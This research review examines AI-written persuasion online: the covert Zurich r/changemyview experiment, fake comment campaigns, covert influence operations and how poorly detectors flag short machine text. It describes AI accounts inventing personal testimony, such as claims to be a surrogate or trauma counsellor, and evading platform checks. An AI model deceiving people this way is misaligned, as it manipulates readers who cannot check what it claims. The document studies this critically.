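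One account, amicaliantes, claimed to have worked as a surrogate mother and used this to argue against a ban on paid surrogacy. A sensible poster who believes that paid surrogates are always exploited would give some weight to a woman who says she had been a paid surrogate and was glad to do it. If the poster then awards a delta, the model has succeeded with a made-up experience that the poster could not check, and its skill in argument may have contributed very little.

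The published delta rates do not separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the invented life stories. An honest forum member could not have claimed to be a surrogate, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor to suit each thread, so the rates also compare people who mostly tell the truth about themselves with a program that was free to invent. Researchers would have to compare replies that made the same argument with and without a life story to find out how much the inventions added.

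Invented testimony is still a realistic part of bad-faith debate, and here it is a bigger problem than the false claims in the laboratory conversations, because readers can check a statistic but not whether an anonymous stranger once worked in a women's refuge. Asking for proof would also be cruel if the story were true.

### What the archived comments contain

After the disclosure, Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them, from 33 accounts, in *How Far Did They Go?* The typical comment was 226 words long.

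| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Claimed an identity in the first person | 42.9% |
| Mentioned an identity the researchers coded as the other person's | 46.1% |
| Cited an outside authority, such as a law or a study | 74.8% |
| Appealed to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Claimed formal credentials | 3.9% |
| Challenged or corrected the poster | 93.3% |
| Conceded or agreed with something | 72.6% |

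The first figure is the most important for judging the experiment. It amounts to 657 comments claiming a personal identity or experience, and every claim was false because a language model has no job, race or past. False testimony was therefore routine, although the examples reported in newspapers were extreme. The accounts claimed ordinary experience much more often than professional rank. A claim to have met many construction workers is less likely to be questioned than a claim to be a doctor, which invites questions about medicine.

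The last two rows overlap. At least 66 per cent of comments must have both conceded something and challenged the poster, which fits the agreeable manner that Dönmez and Falenska found in older models.

Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the accounts "inverted" the normal pattern of human argument on the forum, using far more authority and disagreement. This conclusion is less secure than the counts. The human figures come from other studies of the forum, not from people commenting in the same threads, and Jaidka and Ahmed call a comparison within threads a priority for future work. The forum also requires every direct reply to challenge some part of the post. Almost all of the accounts' comments appear to have been direct replies, so one would expect a disagreement rate near 100 per cent from anybody who followed the rule. Human samples that include later remarks in a thread would contain more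 agreement.

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, coded the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of its decisions about identity and found no systematic errors, but their published examples raise doubts about the second row. The model counted one comment as targeting the other person's identity because it mentioned teenagers, and another because it mentioned American tourists and Europeans. Those were groups under discussion and may have had nothing to do with the poster. First-person claims are easier to recognise, so the 42.9 per cent figure is probably more reliable.

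The model also checked the comments for eight kinds of faulty reasoning. The most common, in 43.8 per cent of comments, was using a vivid case as evidence of how often something happens. The paper's abstract lists confirmation bias first among the prominent biases, but the model found it in only 24.4 per cent of comments, making it the fifth most common of the eight. Without human comments from the same threads to compare, we cannot tell whether the reasoning in the machine-written comments was worse.

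Jaidka and Ahmed studied the wording of the comments but did not relate it to deltas, so their analysis also does not show which techniques worked. The archive lacks labels for the three conditions, so nobody can use it to check whether the personalised replies contained more invented identities than the generic ones.

### One comment per thread

The accounts generally made their case once in a thread and did not continue the debate. The archive's 1,532 comments come from 1,515 threads, almost exactly one per thread. About 250 of the 1,783 comments in the public tally are missing from the archive, but even if all of them were further comments in the same threads, the average would rise only to 1.2. The published method has no step in which a model reads the poster's answer and responds.

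The experiment therefore tested deceptive persuasion, not sealioning. The man on the town forum asked seven questions, and the damage came from the last six. A poster on r/changemyview who disliked a machine's reply could ignore it and hear no more from that account, so the study provides no evidence of how long people keep answering a tireless questioner or whether they stop using the forum afterwards.

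The experiment did not test false consensus either, because the accounts must almost never have appeared in the same thread. It was not a malicious swarm as Schroeder and colleagues define one, because the published method includes no way for the 34 accounts to coordinate or adapt.

The forum's users were also unusually open to persuasion. Unlike the resident who praised the cycle lane, they had asked strangers to argue with them and had accepted that they might be wrong. This makes r/changemyview a good place to test whether persuasion occurs at all, but a poor guide to how often it would succeed elsewhere. The experiment partly answers Simon and Altay's objection about attention, since posters could scroll past these comments but often engaged with them.

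### Who noticed

In the extended abstract, the researchers write that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. They take this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. But Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that the researchers later said Reddit's automated spam filters had shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts. A shadowban hides an account's posts from everyone else without telling its owner. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that, according to a Reddit spokesperson, the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure.

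Both statements can be true because the readers who argued with the accounts judged the text, while spam filters can use signals that readers don't see, such as how someone created an account or how regularly it posts. The filters may not have detected that a language model was involved. They also missed 13 accounts, which were still active when the moderators published their names, and an operator who didn't answer to an ethics committee could have opened more.

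The forum's rules discourage members from accusing one another of bad faith in the comments, which weakens the users' silence as evidence that they didn't suspect a machine. The moderators had to lift that rule before anyone could discuss the fake accounts under their announcement. Users could have reported suspicions privately, but the moderators say they knew nothing about the experiment until the researchers wrote to them.

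### Disclosure and aftermath

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished collecting data. They apologised for breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators asked them not to publish and filed a complaint with the university. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's users about the experiment.

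Two days later Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a ..." and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the remaining accounts. The company also promised to do more to verify that its users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025).

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies on using AI to reduce political polarisation. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not fully comply with the rules. The moderators say that the committee had considered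 arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

The university formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter reviews, but it also told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. It later distanced itself from the project. The university says in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the lead researcher began the experiment only after leaving in September 2024, and that no Zurich researchers or students were working on it at the time.

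The researchers mainly argued in their defence that people behave differently when they know they are talking to a machine, so only a covert test could measure the danger. Research ethics allows for this argument. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst lists what she would check before allowing a study without consent. The risk should be low, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be worth the intrusion. Participants should learn about the study as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. If the study takes place inside a community, the people who look after it should also give permission.

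The researchers failed to get that permission. Hurst also thinks the trauma counsellor persona probably ruled out calling the study low-risk, though she admits she might not have foreseen it. An abuse survivor who confided in that account would have been confiding in a program whose text a researcher had approved.

They had a better case on whether another method would have worked. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, and Alpert and Adams note that it recruited testers to evaluate the replies. That method deceives nobody, but testers rating an argument written for someone else can only guess whether it would work. As a middle course, the researchers could have asked members to volunteer to receive some machine-written replies over several months, without telling them which ones. Volunteers might have been more suspicious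 than usual, but the suspicion would probably have faded, and the researchers could have asked them later whether their views had really changed.

The faults in the design weaken the argument that the knowledge was worth the intrusion. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a Swiss cantonal ethics commission, told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics", which seems right here. The researchers deceived people to measure the effect of deception outside the laboratory, but the figure they reported mixes argument with invented testimony and leaves out more than half of the posts.

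Some of the harm fell on people who never spoke to one of the accounts. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they are not talking to bots, and whether the forum can serve its purpose if they don't. Some people fear this suspicion more than manipulation. Researchers could use the forum's records to check whether regular members posted less, or awarded fewer deltas, after April 2025. A fall would be hard to attribute to this episode alone, since chatbots were spreading at the time.

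The researchers eventually apologised to the forum's users, agreed not to publish and said they had permanently stopped using the data. The moderators had asked for this, and it discourages others from repeating the experiment. It also means outsiders are unlikely ever to see how the replies fared on the 583 posts the analysis left out.

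## Where machine-written argument has been used, and how far it reached

The Zurich researchers knew which comments their models had written and could count the deltas those comments received. Nobody keeps such records when people use language models to write to regulators, run covert political campaigns or argue about football. News reports on these uses often conflate how much text someone produced, how much attention people paid to it and whether it changed a decision, though the gaps between these can be enormous.

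### Fake comments before language models

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, many in the names of real people who had not agreed to take part. A 19-year-old college student who supported net neutrality filed another 7.7 million, using software that made up names and addresses.

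Form letters and simple software were enough to produce the comments, so no language model was needed. The comments probably made little difference to the outcome. The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, had announced his plan to repeal the rules before the comments began arriving in large numbers, and the commission approved the repeal by three votes to two, along party lines.

The case supports Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument that text was already easy to produce. Anyone who blames language models for a later flood of comments therefore has to show that the models did something form letters could not have done. One candidate is varied wording, since a model can word every comment differently and repeated wording helped analysts spot many of the 2017 fakes.

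### The South Coast air rules

The best-known recent case involves the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules to move households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. Manufacturers would have paid a fee on each gas appliance, and heat pumps were to reach 30 per cent of sales by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2036. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than half a dozen comments, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. In June 2025 the board rejected them by seven votes to five.

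GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company in Washington that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

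Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency contacted 172 of the people named on the emails to ask whether they had sent them. Of the five who answered, two confirmed their emails and three said they knew nothing about them. Staff also found an email thanking the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule his own agency had written, and several messages from a single CiviClick address that carried different people's names.

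Three denials are a good reason to investigate, but five answers are far too few to judge the other 20,000 emails. Fakes would make up less than 2 per cent of the sample if everyone who ignored the agency had really written, and 99 per cent if none of them had. Either is possible in principle, because people whose names had been misused might take the agency's message for spam, and people who had commented months earlier might not bother to confirm it. The agency said it could not draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

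The evidence that AI wrote the emails is even weaker than the evidence that they were sent without people's consent. The headline of the reprinted investigation calls the comments AI-generated, but the article says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, later told the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that the company had not used AI on this campaign, although it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. A Sierra Club campaigner who supported the rules told Takemura he was highly sceptical of the denial. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the agency never definitively concluded that AI had generated the comments. The public record does not rule out the possibility that they were form letters like those used in 2017.

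Many of the emails may be genuine. Clevinger said his company contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates, which would mean about 4 per cent responded. A regulator would still be wrong to treat 20,000 such emails as a measure of public opinion, since nobody knows what the rest thought.

People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink, advertising his own work in a sponsored article, said they had made "a massive difference in turning the tide". The board was also under plenty of other pressure. The region's top federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about the cost. One changed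 vote would have produced a tie, so a small influence could have mattered, but none of this establishes that any board member changed sides because of the emails.

In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and a similar one, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). No formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote that month, and no outcome seems to have become public since. The agency is considering ways to check that commenters are human.

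Two smaller cases offer better evidence that officials paid attention. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, apparently from their constituents, and learned that those constituents hadn't sent them. CiviClick had produced that campaign too. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people told a newspaper that they hadn't sent the comments on air-quality rules submitted under their names. The firm behind those comments also advertises AI, but again there is no proof that it used AI to write them. Both cases involve false consensus, which requires someone's name and an official who believes that person sent the message. The quality of the prose may hardly matter.

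### Agentic flooding

Public bodies also have to handle a growing number of people who use AI in good faith. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define agentic flooding, in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents because most can now use tools such as web search.

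The definition covers two types of surge. In quantitative flooding, more requests arrive, for instance because a chatbot tells people about a benefit they had never heard of. In qualitative flooding, each request becomes longer or more complicated. Limiting how many objections a resident may file would help a planning office with quantitative flooding, but not with a single objection that runs to 90 pages and cites six statutes.

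The researchers had Google's Gemini models search for cases in 13 areas of government in 12 countries, and a person checked the results. They began with 2,288 candidate services and kept 84 cases. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source who attributed the change to AI. Requests had become more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. In 87 per cent of cases, people used a model to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves.

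Some German social courts, which hear disputes over welfare benefits, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025. Some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. At two minutes a page, a clerk would need 133 hours, or more than three working weeks, to read one. The sender may have needed only an afternoon, which would make the gap in effort between writer and reader far larger than in the town forum.

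Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence that AI caused these surges is suggestive at best. Only 25 of the cases have figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. They included only surges that somebody had blamed on AI, so they missed any where nobody noticed the cause. They may also have included some that officials misdiagnosed, since an office with a backlog may find AI a convenient explanation. They judge the strain so far to be modest compared with that from earlier mass comment campaigns.

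Thomas (2026) writes in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* that a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport City Council in Wales is "only growing" and threatens to cloud important issues. Planning Magazine mentions a British service that takes a resident's objection to housing and automatically sends it to every project under review. Its users may sincerely oppose all of those projects without having read about any of them.

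A few of the 84 cases involve organised hostility, such as mass requests for government documents or mass challenges to other people's voter registrations. Some Brazilians tried to claim disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. In most cases, however, the senders were ordinary people acting in good faith who used a chatbot to help express a real grievance or claim.

The senders' sincerity complicates all three views of what language models change. The surges support the argument that the labour of writing was the limit, since people seem to have written more once writing became easier. The argument that attention is the limit doesn't account for public bodies that must give their mail attention because the law requires them to answer it. But these senders exhausted officials without deceiving anyone. Rules against bad faith would leave most of that burden, and rules against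 machine-written text would mainly affect sincere people, including some who could not have written a legal complaint without help.

More responses do not necessarily bring more influence. Authorities in Germany and Japan dismissed consultation responses in batches, and the Japanese authorities also blocked submissions from certain internet addresses. A resident whose comment was dismissed with a batch had less say than she would have had in a consultation with fewer responses, even if she had written the comment herself.

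### Covert campaigns

No official has to read the posts of a covert social media campaign, and most such campaigns seem to have struggled to find readers. The most detailed public evidence comes from OpenAI, which bans accounts that use ChatGPT for covert influence and publishes reports on what their operators did. It grades each campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale. A Category One campaign stays on one platform and finds no audience beyond its own accounts, while a Category Six campaign provokes a policy response or a call for violence.

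OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes two campaigns from China. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) followed in August. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers an Iranian operation and another Russian one, which the company called Dark Clark. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI had placed in Category Five.

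| Campaign | Main use of ChatGPT | Reach according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon (China) | Short comments and images blaming data centres for household electricity bills | Little authentic engagement |
| Tech and Tariffs (China) | Batches of short comments and cartoons, many criticising American tariffs | Little or no visible engagement for most posts; Category One |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Posts promoting a supposed think tank, and some replies to Substack users | Few views for typical posts; lower end of Category Three |
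| Dark Clark (Russia) | Internal reports to an unknown superior | Category Five |

Dark Clark, the campaign with the highest rating, made the least use of machine-written argument. In most cases OpenAI did not see its operators use OpenAI's models to write campaign material. They ran a sham research centre whose employees in Latin America apparently did not know they were working for Russians. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that placing false stories in established media seemed to reach more people than using fake social media accounts. Some of the claimed successes come from the operators' own reports to their bosses, who would have wanted good news, but OpenAI also looked into the impact itself.

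Of these cases, the Burke Institute's replies to Substack users are the most similar to the town forum, because the operators answered real people on subjects those people had raised. But the replies usually ended by asking the reader to follow the institute's channel, which made them closer to advertising than to debate. A user could recognize them as advertising without knowing that a machine had written them.

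OpenAI's earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a network linked to the Russian group Rybar that used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments and posted them from accounts that appeared to be in different parts of the world. Some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the posting account probably mattered more than the use of AI. The network did not assign posts to accounts at random, so differences between the posts may explain some of the gap, but the comparison is still good evidence for Simon and Altay's view that distribution is the bottleneck. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo had similarly said in June 2025 that AI had not generally brought such operations more engagement (WEKU, 2025).

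Anthropic described a more automated case in 2025. A commercial operator used Anthropic's Claude models to run more than 100 political personas and decide when each should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. This case is closer to the malicious swarms that Schroeder and colleagues fear than any in OpenAI's table.

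These reports probably understate what is going on, because a company can describe only the operations it catches, often before they have had time to build an audience. It also cannot see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. In February 2026 OpenAI described a Chinese effort to silence critics that involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models. It learned of the effort largely because someone linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to edit status reports. The size of the workforce also suggests that models had not yet replaced people in such campaigns.

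Engagement is also the wrong measure for some of this activity. The operators behind Data Center Bandwagon also asked for short insults to direct at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident who posts on X as Teacher Li. The Chinese effort described in February included mass posting and abusive complaints against dissidents' accounts. A post meant to make a dissident dread opening his messages only has to reach him, so a campaign to wear dissidents down could succeed completely and still be rated Category One.

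### Replies to a labelled bot

The largest collection of machine-written replies in public debate comes from Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that is openly a bot. Users of X can tag Grok in a thread, and it replies there publicly. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 1,098,394 posts from 182,707 such threads between March and October 2025. Users often asked Grok to settle political arguments. The most common subjects included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety.

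The researchers tested whether people respond to Grok as they respond to each other. Replies in popular threads get more responses whoever writes them, so the researchers compared Grok's posts with people's posts in the same thread, excluding the post that started it. Grok's posts drew 37.5 per cent fewer replies and 8.3 per cent fewer likes. These percentages are approximate because the calculation adds one to every count to handle posts that got no response. The raw averages, not adjusted for thread, were 2.55 replies per Grok post and 4.48 per other post.

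This is weak evidence about covert personas, even though it appears to support the idea that machine-written argument attracts little attention. Grok is openly a machine, and many people may see no point in arguing with one or showing it approval. Grok also posts mostly when asked something, and a good answer tends to end a conversation, whereas a sealion asks questions to prolong one. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that Grok's neutral tone and lack of a social identity put people off, but an operator can easily give a persona strong feelings and a social identity.

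A covert persona would therefore probably draw more replies than Grok does, though we can't estimate how many more from this dataset. Researchers could find out by showing all volunteers in a test forum the same machine-written replies and randomly labelling half of them as bot-written.

Migliarini and colleagues also had another model look for trolling in the threads and sort it into six kinds, including sealioning, but they report no figures for sealioning. Such figures would mostly have described people pestering Grok, which does not get tired, so they would have indicated how often people try the tactic but not how much harm it does.

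### Football fans with ChatGPT

Most people who use a chatbot in an online argument are probably ordinary users rather than foreign agents or lobbyists. To study how such people argue, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Ronaldo's a poser!*, recruited 39 football fans, one of whom withdrew at the start, to debate in groups of three whether Lionel Messi or Cristiano Ronaldo was the better player. In each group, a Messi supporter and a Ronaldo supporter took turns posting for about 45 minutes. A third fan then joined, and all three could post whenever they liked. They could use ChatGPT freely but could not look anything up elsewhere. The researchers read all 256 posts and the fans' exchanges with ChatGPT, and interviewed the fans afterwards.

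Many fans found ChatGPT too even-handed, so they told it to act as a professional debater, a Messi fan or, in one case, a Messi hater. Another fan asked for a poem insulting two other participants and got one about their "zero ball knowledge". When the model stayed too polite, some fans added the abuse themselves. The fans were openly partisan rather than arguing in bad faith, but they worked out within an hour and a half, without any technical skill, how to get a neutral assistant to taunt an opponent.

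ChatGPT also made selective argument easier. One fan asked it about Messi's and Ronaldo's records in the Spanish league and the Champions League, then posted only the Champions League figures, which favoured Ronaldo. The most common fallacy in the posts was the hasty generalisation, a sweeping conclusion drawn from one match or season. Personal attacks appeared in only 23 posts, about one in eleven. The researchers think ChatGPT's help may explain why there were so few, but they had no group that debated without it. The fans may instead have behaved better than usual because researchers were watching their screens.

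When the third fan arrived, some participants relied less on ChatGPT in order to communicate better with the others. Those left without an ally sometimes treated it as a teammate. Both responses are plausible on a real forum, where a resident arguing alone against several neighbours has more reason to turn to a chatbot than one whose friends are in the thread.

The fans' posts also became more alike, even when the writers disagreed. One Messi supporter pasted his opponent's post into ChatGPT and asked for a rebuttal, and the rebuttal followed that post's structure. The final of the 2016 European Championship came up six times in that group's debate. These posts came from fans who sincerely disagreed and had consulted the same chatbot, but a moderator who saw such similar posts on the town forum might reasonably suspect that one person was running several accounts.

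## Telling bad faith and machine authorship apart from honest comment

Moderators of the town forum could ask three things about a suspicious comment: whether its writer is hiding an aim, whether a machine wrote it, and whether the account that posted it is part of a coordinated group. People who call an opponent a bot tend to treat these as one question, but each needs its own evidence, and any combination of answers is possible.

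| Example from the town forum | Bad faith | Machine-written | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man types his seven questions himself | Yes | No | No |
| He pastes in a chatbot's questions instead | Yes | Yes | No |
| A resident asks a chatbot to correct her English | No | Partly | No |
| A cycling club's members agree to post on the same evening | No | No | Yes |
| One operator runs 30 personas | Yes | Yes | Yes |

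Even a perfect detector of machine text would clear the man in the first row and flag the resident in the third. Detecting coordination would also flag the cycling club, whose members do nothing wrong if they say who they are. Researchers therefore usually look for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) defines as accounts acting together with the intent to deceive other users. This definition depends on intent, which is harder to observe than machine authorship or coordination.

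### How well software recognises bad faith

Chen and colleagues found bad faith in most of the replies they studied on X. They also tested whether ChatGPT could label replies the way people did. They gave it each post, its reply and their list of signs, and asked for a yes or no.

| | People judged the reply bad faith | People judged the reply good faith |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flagged it | 252 | 23 |
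| ChatGPT passed it | 19 | 103 |

ChatGPT flagged 93 per cent of the bad-faith replies and 18 per cent of the good-faith ones. Of its 275 flags, 92 per cent were correct, but that figure depends on how common bad faith was in the sample.

Suppose a calmer forum gets 1,000 comments, of which 50 (5 per cent) are in bad faith. With the same error rates, ChatGPT would flag about 46 of those 50 and 173 of the 950 honest comments, so only about one flag in five would be right. If *p* is the share of comments in bad faith, *s* the share of those that a classifier catches and *f* the share of honest comments it wrongly flags, the share of correct flags is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). On this forum, catching every bad-faith comment would barely raise that share, because nearly all the errors are honest comments wrongly flagged. To make even half its flags correct, the classifier would have to cut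 its wrongful flags from 18 per cent of honest comments to about 5 per cent. Its error rates might well differ on another forum, since a friendly remark about bin collections is probably easier to recognise as honest than a sharp reply to the State Department.

The human labels are uncertain too. The first two coders agreed on 87.7 per cent of replies, but two people who each labelled a random two thirds of the replies as bad faith would still agree more than half the time. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The coders' kappa was 0.64, which Chen and colleagues call moderate.

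ChatGPT's kappa was 0.75, and the researchers conclude that it did as well as a human coder. However, they measured ChatGPT's agreement with the settled labels, but the first two coders' agreement with each other. Whenever those two disagreed, a third coder sided with one of them, so on average each matched the settled label about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for ChatGPT. Having helped to set the labels inflates the coders' figure, but the result does not show that ChatGPT was their equal.

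A kappa of 0.64 suggests that people share an idea of bad faith but disagree about borderline cases, partly because the list of signs mixes manners, reasoning and motive. One comment published as an example of good faith agrees with an NBC News post and adds that a woman the network had hired belongs in jail. A coder who cared most about tone might have called it inflammatory. Even perfect agreement would show only that the coders applied the list in the same way, because nobody asked the commenters what they were trying to do.

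### Sealioning as a sequence

When someone on a town forum keeps asking for the same thing through questions that each look fair, software can detect the pattern only by analyzing the whole exchange. Programs that compare sentences by meaning can already do that.

It is harder to tell whether a commenter has ignored a resident's answers. A language model could predict the commenter's next question twice, with and without the resident's last answer. If the answer doesn't improve the prediction, the commenter probably ignored it. The commenter's exchanges with other people would also be useful evidence. Someone who repeats a question to one resident may be confused, but that is probably not the reason if they do it to fifteen residents in a month.

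All these signals can have innocent causes. A resident may repeat a question because a councillor dodged it, and a local reporter may put the same question to every candidate. No published detector seems to combine these signals, though several projects cover part of the problem.

*The Chilling* (2025), a study of replies to journalists, looked for people who replied repeatedly in one conversation, but counted them only if at least one of their replies to the journalist scored above 0.6 for toxicity. It would therefore miss anyone who sealions politely.

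Derailment forecasting is closer, because it follows a conversation as it develops. "Derailment" here usually means that a civil conversation ends in a personal attack. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, trained a small language model on discussions between Wikipedia editors, half of which ended with an offensive comment. When the model was given the last comment, it classified 95.5 per cent of the discussions correctly. When it had to predict the ending from the civil part alone, its accuracy fell to 65.4 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They got better forecasts by having a larger model write five possible continuations and taking a majority vote on whether these became offensive.

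Systems that predict attacks in online conversations are often criticised for false alarms. In *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026), nine volunteers read conversations from r/changemyview one comment at a time and raised an alarm if they expected an attack. In their second round, they raised false alarms in 15.6 per cent of the conversations that stayed civil, compared with 36.2 per cent for the best existing model. They seemed to sense when a tense moment would pass, but they caught only 56 per cent of the attacks.

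The researchers then added a similar step to the model. Before the system raises an alarm, another model writes ten possible next replies, and the system waits if more than seven are calm. On the full test set, this cut the false alarm rate from 34.3 to 26.7 per cent without reducing overall accuracy. However, the share of attacks it caught fell from 76.1 to 68.4 per cent. If one conversation in 20 ended in an attack, about one alarm in eight would be right.

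A good forecaster might warn the town forum's moderator that the cycle lane thread was heading for trouble, but it could lead her to blame the wrong person, because any personal attack would probably come from the resident. The man's parting remark would be a better clue than his questions. In one of the study's paraphrased examples of escalating language, a commenter tells someone that not wanting to talk shows they can't defend their position. The man ended the exchange by saying roughly the same thing more politely.

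*Toxicity Ahead* (2025) tested forecasts on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code, using a language model's summary of how each discussion developed. This approach may work better for sealioning, since a summary could record that someone has asked for the same figures four times. But according to *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026), researchers have barely explored how well forecasting models work in communities other than the ones they were built for. A small forum also has few threads for training its own model.

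A recent measure of hostile questioning would also miss him. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model score single messages from 0 to 4 on ten features to measure how willing a writer seems to engage with another view. Each point for confrontational questioning, such as "How can you possibly believe that?", lowers the overall score by 0.122. Each point for inviting curiosity, such as asking someone to help you understand their view, raises it by 0.179, more than any other feature. The man says he is only trying to understand, so he would probably score well. The resident's last message would lose 0.351 for each point of negative emotion. The measure was designed to study how language models give advice, where it makes sense to treat a curious question as a good sign.

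### Recognising machine text in short comments

Most readers can barely tell machine text from human text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-descriptions, some written by AI, and were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55 per cent. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of AI-generated content, and in 17 of them the researchers doubted that people do better than chance. However, people who use language models for writing every day have identified AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and pointed to the phrases that gave it away. A forum may well have a few such readers, but other users can't easily tell them from people who are merely confident.

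Many detection programs measure how predictable each word is to a language model, because machine text tends to use likelier words. Others learn from labelled examples. Programs of the first kind average their scores over the whole passage, and this average varies more when there are fewer words. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) calculates the effect on short comments. Suppose a detector's cut-off lies *z* standard deviations above the average score for human passages of length *n*₀. If that average stays the same at every length, the share of human passages the detector wrongly flags at length *n* is 1 − Φ(*z*√(*n*/*n*₀)), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of human passages at one length will flag 5 per cent at half that length and 12 per cent at a quarter of it.

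Janga and Zhan also tested real detectors. For Binoculars, a free program, they set a cut-off that should wrongly flag 5 per cent of human passages of 200 tokens (words or parts of words). The same cut-off wrongly flagged 29 per cent of human passages of ten tokens. Another detector wrongly flagged only 1 per cent at that length, because short human passages scored lower on average, but it missed nearly all the machine text. Setting a separate cut-off for each length removed the extra false flags but did not make the detectors much more useful. Binoculars then caught 59 per cent of machine passages at 200 tokens and 10.5 per cent at ten. Janga and Zhan propose that detectors should sometimes return "not enough text", which would be the right result for a comment such as "Do you have a source for that?", at about eight tokens.

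Detectors vary widely in accuracy on texts of around 50 words. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found that RADAR wrongly flagged 61 per cent of human texts of that length. Fast-DetectGPT flagged only 1 per cent, but the share of machine texts it caught fell from 72 to 32 per cent. Binoculars stayed stable in that study, but Janga and Zhan found that its rate of false flags rose to between 17 and 19 per cent at 50 and 100 tokens. The two studies used different texts and cut-offs, so a forum would do well to test any detector on its own old posts first.

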